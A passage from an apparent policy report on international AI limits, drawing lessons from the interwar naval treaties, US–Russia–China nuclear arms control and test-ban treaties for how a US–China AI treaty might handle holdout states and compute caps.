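A holdout can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so no single measure would work against Russia, the Netherlands and China alike. Russia has nuclear weapons but little AI compute, so chip controls would work much better against it than threats of attack. The Netherlands could not resist military pressure from either leader, but other countries would struggle to punish it by cutting off technology, because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. China is strong in arms and trade and is trying to become strong in chips as well.

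### When the holdout is an ally

If Britain stayed out of a treaty between the United States and China, China could not attack British data centres without risking war with NATO, and the United States might be reluctant to punish an ally. China would also suspect that the refusal suited the United States, because American companies could move forbidden projects to Britain while the United States itself kept to the rules. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers already work in Britain.

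One solution would be to count an ally's compute as part of its protector's. If the treaty allowed the United States 50 units of compute and Britain held 5 without joining, the American limit would fall to 45 until Britain joined. This would give the United States a strong reason to get Britain to join, and it has more leverage to do so than China because Britain depends on it for chips and security. The same rule would count the compute of China's partners outside the treaty against China's limit.

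This would be unfair to a leader that could not control its ally, and the two sides would argue about which countries counted as allies. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, deal with both sides. The two leaders would still have to work together to persuade or threaten a country with no protector, and each might try to win it over to its own side instead.

### The talks so far

The United States and China have promised to talk and to notify each other, but they have not agreed to any limits on AI development. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on the dialogue and incident channel described earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes nearly identical wording from both.

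The Tribune points out that the United States and China have not defined an incident. It argues that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also does not cover other countries. If each pair of AI powers wanted its own, three states would need three channels and five would need ten.

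Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead talked about keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help with a later treaty, because governments that test models the same way are more likely to agree on which are dangerous.

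Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later announced the understanding, described earlier, on military decisions.

The United Nations process includes far more countries. Representatives of 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will take place in New York in 2027. Every government has an equal seat, and a panel of 40 independent scientists provides evidence. But the dialogue covers only civilian AI. Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged this limit and added that the same models and chips are already in military use.

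The main arrangements and proposals at the end of 2026 were these:

| Arrangement or proposal | Who takes part | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two states | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | Warning each other of serious incidents |
| US–China military understanding | Two states | Keeping humans involved in military decisions |
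| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussing civilian AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders at first, none from the US or China | Proposing tests, incident reports and a UN body |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, led by China | Helping members develop AI |
| Pax Silica | Nearly two dozen states, led by the US | Securing supply chains |

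None of them caps training, chips or research. The narrowest would be the easiest to turn into a treaty between the two leading AI powers, while the UN dialogue already has the wide membership that a lasting halt would need.

Three-way talks have made even less progress. Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times reports that the three agreed on nothing significant.

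## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 five great powers (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their principal weapon, the battleship, until the end of 1936. Three of them later extended the limits to smaller ships, but the other two stayed out. The system broke down when Japan left it.

### The bargain of 1922

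The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns of more than 8 inches. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Compared with the US | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
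| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Historians usually quote the 1922 treaty's capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, although its tonnage limits give France and Italy 1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start building a new one for ten years. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

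Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one, which they considered the minimum for winning a war. Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would build no new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, and it made the same promise about some of its own. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. A battle fleet needed bases nearby for fuel and repairs, so the ban made Japan the strongest naval power in its own waters. The United States also had to guard the Atlantic. If it had kept a third of its capital ships there, it would have had 350,000 tons left for the Pacific, only slightly more than Japan.

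France first demanded 350,000 tons but accepted half of that, partly because the others made concessions on cruisers and submarines. Italy accepted a low limit because France had to accept the same one.

### Why five states could agree

All the main powers wanted to save money. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that the navy was the largest item in Japan's budget and the largest single expense in America's. The United States could have afforded a naval arms race, but Japan could not, and even Britain would have struggled after the First World War. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, preferred a 60 per cent ratio to a race that Japan would lose. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that he also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet.

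Battleships were also easy to count because they took years to build and were too big to hide. The parties could therefore do without inspections, which Britain and France could not agree on for armies and air forces. Each party told the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and how large it was. A ship's weight was harder to check. In the mid-1930s Italy built battleships of more than 40,000 tons and claimed that they were within the 35,000-ton limit.

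The conference also produced political agreements, without which the ratios might have been unacceptable. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and in a war against both, the United States would have had 525,000 tons to their 840,000. American delegates therefore insisted that the alliance end, and a looser treaty among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced it. Britain and the United States saw little risk of war with each other, so neither demanded a fleet as large as its two main rivals' fleets combined. Such a demand can make equal ceilings impossible among three states.

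A codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley also helped the American negotiators by reading the other delegations' telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, the office read nearly 5,000 messages, which revealed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the results as "of mixed importance". The telegrams probably helped the United States get better terms more than they helped the five powers reach agreement, since Katō already preferred 60 per cent to a naval race. But many Japanese officers resented the low ratio for years.

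### Competition moves to cruisers

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed applying similar ratios to smaller warships, but Britain and France refused. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies soon began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. They also had room to build aircraft carriers, because they had used nearly all of their allowances for battleships but little of their allowances for carriers, as the U.S. Navy notes. The treaty also let each party convert two unfinished or unwanted capital ships into large carriers. Carriers later replaced battleships as the most important warships.

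President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers. France and Italy declined, and the remaining three failed to agree, mainly because of a dispute between Britain and the United States. Both could accept equality, but they wanted different fleets. The Americans proposed 300,000 tons each and wanted 25 large cruisers for the long distances of the Pacific. The British wanted 70 cruisers totalling 560,000 tons, many of them smaller, to protect trade routes across their empire. Japan again asked for 70 per cent, but its demand did not decide the outcome.

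Three years later in London, the same three powers succeeded by dividing cruisers into two classes. The Depression had also given them a new reason to save money. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* sets these limits, in tons:

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
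| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The Americans got more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. Japan got almost exactly 70 per cent of the American tonnage overall, but less in heavy cruisers. However, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so that Japan could have 72 per cent of the American tonnage in that class until 1936.

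France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept these limits, because they could not settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean. The other three powers still benefited from limiting one another, so they were a minimum group in the sense used earlier, but Britain had to consider what France and Italy might build.

### Japan leaves

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington treaty. Under its terms, notice from one party ended the treaty for all five. At a new conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for every navy. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* shows that Britain and the United States rejected this and that France and Italy had practically agreed to do the same. Japan walked out in January 1936. Italy, then under sanctions for invading Ethiopia, stayed to the end but refused to sign.

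Britain, France and the United States signed a much weaker treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of ships and guns but not the size of fleets, since none of the three would cap its numbers while Japan was free to build. The parties also promised to exchange building plans every year and give four months' notice before starting a ship. Davis (1936) told the US Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the missing signatures and the lack of limits on total tonnage were "regrettable but unavoidable".

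### The escalator clauses

The treaties of 1930 and 1936 contained escalator clauses, which let the parties exceed their limits if a state outside threatened them. These clauses are the clearest historical example of a way to keep a treaty going despite a dangerous holdout. The three main ones were as follows:

| Clause | Trigger | What the parties could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | A party judged that an outsider's new ships threatened its security | Exceed its limits after giving notice; the others could then make a proportionate increase |
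| 1936, Article 4 | A party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14-inch guns by April 1937 | Use 16-inch guns |
| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider ordered, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine above the limits | Give notice, consult for three months, then exceed the limits |

Britain was the first to use Article 21, announcing in July 1936 that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit. According to The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), one reason was that European states not bound by the limits had begun or planned more than 70 submarines. The United States replied "very reluctantly" that it would keep 40,000 tons too, and Japan announced that it would keep extra destroyers and submarines. The newspaper complained that a Mediterranean problem had spread to the Pacific.

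Winston Churchill pointed out in Parliament that Britain did not need anyone's permission to invoke the escalator clause (Hansard, 1936). Japan had to invoke it separately for its submarines because Britain had named only destroyers. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the US State Department accepted Japan's right to be the sole judge of whether its security required the submarines. Japan gave formal notice in December that it would keep 15,598 extra tons (Evening Post, *Escalator Clause*, 1936). These increases are weak evidence of how such a clause would affect a lasting treaty, because the tonnage limits applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired.

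The clause on guns took effect in 1937, after Japan refused to accept the 14-inch limit despite British appeals. The United States gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new battleships because new designs would have taken an extra 18 months and it needed the ships quickly.

The hardest test came in 1938, when the treaty powers heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons, a figure reported by Time. They asked Japan for its plans and warned that they would have to believe the reports unless it denied them, according to an ibiblio chronology. Japan refused to provide the information. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted privately that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. The treaty powers invoked Article 25 anyway. Japan had in fact begun the battleship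 Yamato in 1937, and it displaced more than 60,000 tons, well above the reported figure.

Hull, the American Secretary of State, had wanted no upper limit on the new ships. After three months of talks, Britain, France and the United States agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons, an increase of 29 per cent. The British navy minister told Parliament that this was higher than his government wanted but the lowest figure the others would accept (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and signed a matching agreement with Germany. Italy accepted the new limit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

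The clauses therefore preserved some agreement that might otherwise have ended, and in 1938 they led to a higher limit instead of none. But the possibility that other powers would invoke them did not restrain Japan, and every use of the clauses permitted more or larger weapons.

### How much the number of powers mattered

Five states reached agreement in 1922 and three failed to in 1927, so the number of powers negotiating cannot fully explain the outcomes. The 1927 dispute in Geneva was between Britain and the United States, which both accepted equality but wanted different kinds of ship. They might just as easily have failed to agree if Japan had not taken part.

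Having several powers did make the system more fragile, because it connected rivalries in different parts of the world. In 1935 Britain separately agreed to let Germany build up to 35 per cent of the British tonnage. France then exceeded its own allowance for new battleships, and when Britain objected, France replied that Britain had undermined earlier limits by making the German deal. Britain's own position was also becoming harder. Under the 1922 limits, its 525,000 tons of capital ships slightly exceeded the combined 490,000 tons of two possible enemies, Japan and Italy. A German fleet at the agreed 35 per cent would add about 184,000 tons, bringing the possible enemies' total to 674,000.

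Britain found it harder to grant Japan naval equality because it also had to protect itself in Europe, while Japan could keep its fleet in one region. The United States had a similar difficulty because it had two oceans to defend, so Japan's demand would have been a serious problem even in a treaty between only the United States and Japan.

Politics inside Japan was probably the main reason for the collapse. Its navy had split between officers who supported the treaties and a "Fleet Faction" that opposed them, and the opponents gained influence along with the ultranationalists in the 1930s. Many Japanese saw the lower ratio as an insult, but Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku argued that it favoured Japan, because without a treaty American industry could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. The government had accepted that argument in 1922 but no longer did.

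Weak verification mattered less, since Italy's cheating did not bring down the Washington treaty and Japan left openly, by giving notice. Secrecy became a serious problem only afterwards, when the remaining parties had to guess what Japan was building. Limits on battleships became less valuable as carriers, aircraft and submarines improved, but Japan's complaint was about its rank and its security in the Pacific, which better definitions of warships would not have settled.

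### What carries over to AI

A large data centre is the closest AI parallel to a battleship. Both are expensive, few states can afford the biggest, and outsiders can see them being built. The United States also had the greatest capacity to win a race in 1922, as it does in AI today. A weaker AI power might therefore accept an unequal limit for Katō's reason, especially if it also received a concession like the ban on Pacific bases, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses. But China's leaders would have to believe that they were likely to lose the race, and they may instead expect better algorithms or domestic chips to close the gap.

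The cruiser race suggests that narrow limits can shift competition to whatever they leave out. A cap on the largest training runs, for example, could push developers into improving algorithms, training existing models further or running more copies of them. The Washington treaty did bar its members from building oversized warships for non-members or transferring their own warships to foreign navies. A similar rule for AI chips would be more effective, because most states that want advanced chips have to import them.

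The naval treaties were workable because battleships took several years to build, which made two years' notice of withdrawal reasonable. AI data centres are growing far too quickly for that. AI can also be downloaded, unlike a battleship, and a single superintelligence might give its owner control of the world, which one extra ship would not have done.

This last difference makes an escalator clause much riskier for AI. If Japan built a larger battleship, the United States could restore the balance by building one too. If an outsider trained a dangerous AI system and the parties responded by training their own, they would add to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Such a clause would make sense only for AI that threatened the balance of power without risking a catastrophe for everyone.

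The parties could allow for this by setting a second, absolute limit. Suppose they normally capped training runs at 10^23 operations and considered anything above 10^24 too dangerous. If an outsider exceeded the lower limit, the parties could increase their own runs to match, but only up to 10^24 operations. If the outsider went past that too, they would have to respond by cutting off its supply of chips, imposing sanctions or, in the extreme, sabotaging the project.

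They would also need to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger the clause. In 1938 the treaty powers acted on rumours and Japan's silence, and happened to be right. With AI, a mistaken report about a secret data centre could lead the parties to raise everyone's limits. Article 25 let the parties keep exceeding the old limits until the treaty expired, even if the threat disappeared. An AI treaty could instead make each increase expire after a few months unless the parties renewed it, although a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

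## Nuclear limits between two superpowers and the arrival of China

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons. Those three states took no part in that agreement or later ones, and for decades their absence did not stop the superpowers from agreeing. Since 2018, however, the United States has given China's weapons as a reason for leaving one treaty and letting another expire.

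### How two states agreed while others had nuclear weapons

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missile submarines, because both countries were American allies. The United States refused to bargain over weapons that belonged to other governments.

The 1972 agreement did not settle this dispute. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), it allowed the United States up to 710 submarine missile launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to scrap older launchers to reach its ceiling. According to NTI, an American non-profit, the Soviet Union also declared that it could add submarines if America's NATO allies acquired more than they already had in service or under construction. This claim resembled the naval escalator clauses, except that the United States did not accept it. The higher Soviet ceiling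 also made some allowance for American advantages outside the agreement, such as long-range bombers and bases near Soviet territory.

The dispute returned in the 1980s, when the superpowers discussed intermediate-range missiles. In November 1983 the Soviet negotiator offered to set it aside for a time if the United States cancelled all 572 missiles it planned for Europe and the Soviet Union cut its own force by the same number, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. The offer failed. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed separate talks with Britain and France, which some specialists saw as an attempt to divide NATO. France was expanding its force and had just deployed a submarine that could carry 96 warheads.

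In February 1987 the Soviet Union dropped the demand but kept the right to raise it in later talks. That December the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied worldwide, so the Soviet Union also gave up missiles that faced China, while China kept its own.

The superpowers could leave smaller nuclear powers out of their treaties because their own arsenals were so large. *The Three-Competitor Future* (Rusten and Melamed, 2023) reports that they had more than 30,000 warheads each at their peaks. Another 1,000 warheads on one side would have added about 3 per cent to its arsenal. American planners treated the smaller powers as "lesser included cases", meaning that a force able to deter Moscow could deter anyone else.

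China also posed little threat to the United States at the time. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese sources to argue that Beijing built its 1980s nuclear force against the Soviet Union and stopped once it could strike back at Soviet cities. China could hardly retaliate against the United States, which was then almost an ally.

Cutting the two largest arsenals made the others more important. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. A third state with 1,000 such warheads would have about 65 per cent as many as either country was allowed.

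### How large China's arsenal is

None of the three largest arsenals now has a legal limit. These are estimates for early 2026:

| | Warheads available to the military | Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |

The deployed totals for Russia and the United States exceed 1,550 partly because New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Including retired warheads, Russia has about 5,420 and the United States 5,042, according to LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), which cites the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. France has about 290 warheads and Britain 225.

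The Pentagon estimates that China had about 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and just over 600 by 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Independent estimates start higher, at 290 in 2019, so they show the arsenal roughly doubling instead of tripling. The two sets of figures agree fairly well on its present size, which *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts at approximately 600.

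The growth of China's arsenal may have slowed. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024 and that SIPRI estimates China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. At that rate, China would need 19 years to reach 1,000. It would have to add an average of 76 a year to get there by the end of 2030.

### The end of the INF Treaty

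The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the INF Treaty, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 (National Security Archive, 2019). The American government accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. It also insisted that China was a key reason for its decision, according to *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues, 2020). China had never joined the treaty and was free to deploy as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

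Russia's violation was probably the more important cause. China already had missiles of this type in 1987, and the United States signed the treaty anyway. Without a violation, the United States would have found it much harder to justify leaving. But China's growing missile force gave it less reason to save the treaty, because even if Russia had complied fully, American forces in Asia would still have lacked weapons that China had in large numbers.

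### The expiry of New START

New START took effect in 2011 and relied on inspections, which the United States and Russia paused during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the limits. Talks on a replacement had already broken down because of the invasion.

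In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, according to *What comes after New START?* from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. President Trump did not accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that an agreement that ignored China's build-up would leave America less safe, according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). Other officials blamed Russian violations and flaws in the treaty's design, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*.

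China therefore mattered more here than in 2019, since Russia was offering to keep the limits. But the growth of China's arsenal cannot fully explain why the United States turned down one more year of limits. China would probably have added fewer than 100 warheads in that year, and the United States could have started expanding its own force afterward. The lack of inspections and Trump's low opinion of the treaty probably mattered too.

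Experts disagree about whether 1,550 warheads are enough to deter both Russia and China. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, a 2022 study by Matthew Kroenig, argues that the United States will probably need more. American planners traditionally assign warheads to the important targets in each rival country, including its nuclear weapons. China has built about 320 missile silos since 2020. Assigning two warheads to each silo would require about 640, or 41 per cent of the United States' New START limit.

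Rusten and Melamed think that 1,550 deployed strategic warheads should be enough for the United States until at least 2035 if China's arsenal grows no faster than the Pentagon expects. They argue that deterrence depends on being able to retaliate, and that even a joint Russian and Chinese attack could not destroy enough American weapons to prevent retaliation. Kroenig thinks a third nuclear power does require a larger American arsenal, because the United States also wants to be able to destroy its rivals' weapons.

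### Why equal limits do not suit three nuclear powers

Nelson and O'Hanlon argue in the Brookings essay cited earlier that equal ceilings would not be stable among the three powers. The United States would not let Russia and China each match it, and they would not accept a combined total below the American one.

If one country tried to match two rivals' combined arsenals, the buildup could continue indefinitely. Suppose the United States built enough warheads to equal Russia's 4,400 and China's 620 combined, a total of 5,020. If Russia then insisted on parity with the United States, it would also build up to 5,020, and the United States would need 5,640. Each further round would add 620 warheads to both arsenals, even if China built no more.

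Nelson and O'Hanlon propose transparency instead of binding limits. Governments would exchange data, explain their plans and endorse rough benchmarks for the size of their forces. Monitoring would show whether a state was broadly following its plans, without trying to verify exact numbers. Britain and France would take part from the start, and India, Pakistan and Israel might join later. The data would cover missile defences as well as nuclear weapons. The aim is to stop each government from assuming the worst about the others. This could prevent a build-up caused by misunderstanding, but it would not stop a state that had decided to build more weapons.

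### Other designs for three powers

Proposals for bringing China into nuclear arms control differ mainly in how much they ask of it at the start:

| Design | What states would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | Accept the same limit on the same weapons | China could expand a great deal and still comply |
| Trade between weapon types | Choose different mixes of weapons under a broad limit | States have to agree how to compare the weapons |
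| Two-state deals | Renew US–Russian limits and negotiate with China separately | China has no limits at first |
| Freeze | Stop adding to existing forces | It preserves the American and Russian lead |
| Notification and data exchange | Warn of missile launches and describe forces or plans | It limits nothing |

A common ceiling at New START's level would let China increase its deployed warheads from 34 to 1,550. In the Hamburg report, an American, a Russian and a Chinese expert all prefer to avoid a treaty that would permit such a large increase.

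They also discuss putting several types of weapon under one limit. China has many land-based missiles of intermediate range, whereas the United States relies more on submarines and bombers. A limit that covered all of these could be the same for both countries even if their forces differed. But a state might not agree to count a missile that can reach only neighbouring countries the same as one that can reach another continent.

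Another agreement between the United States and Russia would be simpler, because both are used to equality with each other and have far more warheads than anyone else. Rusten and Melamed would keep the limit at 1,550 warheads for another ten years while starting a dialogue with China. Kroenig suggests that a higher limit might satisfy both the United States and Russia if China settled for less than parity. A 2002 treaty allowed each of them between 1,700 and 2,200. Kroenig and Massa's conditional lower cap, described earlier, would let China influence such a treaty before joining it.

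The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls for the United States and Russia to resume talks while all five long-established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. China would have to stop expanding its forces before catching up with the United States and Russia, so it would probably want something in return.

Launch notification is the least demanding measure and doesn't require countries to reveal how many warheads they have. The United States and Russia have warned each other of long-range missile tests since 1988, and Russia and China have a similar agreement. CISAC suggests extending this practice to all five powers.

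States can adopt these designs one after another, and the Hamburg report accepts that the next agreement might involve only two of the three states. Because the arsenals still differ so much in size, a renewed US–Russian limit combined with launch notification looks more achievable than a three-way cap. But it requires the United States to accept, for some years, a treaty that leaves China free to expand its arsenal.

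### Why China and Russia refuse

China's main argument against joining three-way talks with the United States and Russia is that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador said that expecting China to join was not "fair, reasonable or realistic", according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. Rusten and Melamed add that Chinese leaders suspect the United States of trying to make its advantage permanent and to learn more about China's nuclear force, which depends partly on secrecy.

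China also worries that the United States could destroy most of its missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. Suppose a strike destroyed 90 per cent of the Chinese warheads able to reach the United States, and each of America's 44 long-range interceptors could stop one of the rest. If China had 300 such warheads, 30 would survive the strike and none would get through. If it had 1,000, 100 would survive and 56 would get through. One interception each is an optimistic assumption, and CISAC thinks China's current missiles could easily overwhelm the interceptors. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons the United States builds.

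Trump's planned "Golden Dome" defence, which would include interceptors in space, makes this concern more serious. China and Russia jointly condemned the plan in 2025, as ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) reports. So far the United States has not offered to limit Golden Dome. Such an offer might do more to bring China into talks than further complaints about China's warheads.

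Russia wants Britain and France to take part in talks. Both are American allies, and together they have about 515 warheads, not far short of China's 620. If China's arsenal is too large for the United States to ignore, Russia has a reasonable argument for counting the British and French arsenals too. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* reports that Britain's ambassador appeared to reject the idea, saying that talks should focus on China, Russia and the United States. China makes a similar argument, that talks should focus on the large nuclear powers, but does not count itself among them.

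The United States, Russia and China disagree about who should negotiate as well as the terms. The United States wants to add China, Russia wants to add Britain and France, and China wants the two largest powers to reduce their arsenals first. The superpowers set aside the dispute over allied forces in 1972 and 1987, but it has returned now that the United States also wants to count a third state's forces.

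There are a few signs of movement. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped building. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, still almost three times as many as China has now. But The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations.

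### Whether three powers have caused an arms race

In a 2022 study, Kroenig looked for evidence that the United States, Russia and China were building nuclear weapons in response to one another, and found surprisingly little. The United States was mainly replacing old weapons and had not tried to match Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. Russia had begun replacing its own old weapons before either of the others started to expand. The exceptions included a low-yield American submarine warhead intended to counter Russia's short-range weapons, and some new Russian weapons that seemed to be a response to American missile defences.

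The study's explanation of China's build-up was less certain. China might have expanded its arsenal to protect its ability to retaliate, support a new nuclear strategy, discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, or gain the status of a superpower. Kroenig doubted the first explanation because the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, almost two decades before the build-up became obvious, and because silos are easy targets.

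Zhang's account answers part of this objection. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary only after 2011 and decided on the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, so much of the delay came before they saw a need to respond. Silos also make more sense if China can launch the missiles in them before an attack arrives, and the Pentagon believes China is developing this ability. If Zhang is right, the cycle of action and reaction between the United States and China is stronger than Kroenig found. It is still a contest between two states, though, and Russia's weapons have little to do with it.

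Events since 2022 give the study mixed support. SIPRI estimates that the number of deployed American warheads did not change in 2025, despite China's growth. Russia's rose for a fourth year, to its highest level since 2017, but remained close to America's. These figures are from January 2026, before New START expired, so they cannot show what the three states will do without limits. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the world's total, now 12,187 warheads, to start rising in the coming years. A clearer test will be whether the United States moves stored warheads onto its missiles and, if so, whether Russia and China respond.

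### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear power can be safe with far fewer weapons than its rivals if enough of them would survive an attack to threaten terrible retaliation. This is why China could stop building in the 1980s and the superpowers could tolerate smaller arsenals. The same may not be true of AI, because a state with a tenth of its rival's compute might have no way to counter a superintelligence that could disable its weapons or take control of its economy.

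As with battleships, states have time to respond when a rival builds more warheads, but a lead in AI could grow too quickly for others to match. Transparency without limits on what states build would therefore achieve less for AI than for nuclear weapons. It could reassure governments that would hold back if they knew others were doing the same, but it would not protect them from a superintelligence that a rival was openly building.

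AI could weaken the nuclear deterrence that smaller powers rely on. *Страх в Китай*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report, describes a review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Some of the researchers fear that American AI will make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. If so, China might want more warheads and be less willing to accept limits on them, even while negotiating about AI.

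The nuclear treaties suggest that the level of a cap affects how many states it must cover. When the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, no third state could come close to matching them within the life of a treaty. An AI treaty with a high cap could leave out smaller states for the same reason, although it might permit dangerous systems. A treaty with a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose could not leave them out.

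## Nuclear treaties with many members: test bans and nonproliferation

The agreements that capped the superpowers' arsenals had only two members, but most of the world's countries have signed three other nuclear treaties: the Partial Test Ban of 1963, the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Comprehensive Test Ban of 1996. The first two took effect within two years. The Comprehensive Test Ban still has not, because any of 44 named states can block it by not ratifying.

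### A test ban that two nuclear powers ignored

In October 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on banning all nuclear tests. They stopped testing while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the talks stalled over inspections. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By the end of 1962 it considered eight to ten visits a year enough, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three.

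In August 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It took effect two months later, once all three had ratified it. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reports 116 signatories. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

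The treaty was still worthwhile for its members. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests, and the radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world. Ending those tests removed most of the problem, whatever France and China did. The superpowers also gave up little, because they could keep developing weapons underground and the two holdouts were too far behind for their tests to change the balance of power. The superpowers were therefore a minimum group, probably even without Britain. The holdouts' tests added some fallout but did not undo what the members had achieved, whereas a single holdout with superintelligence might undo what an AI treaty had achieved.

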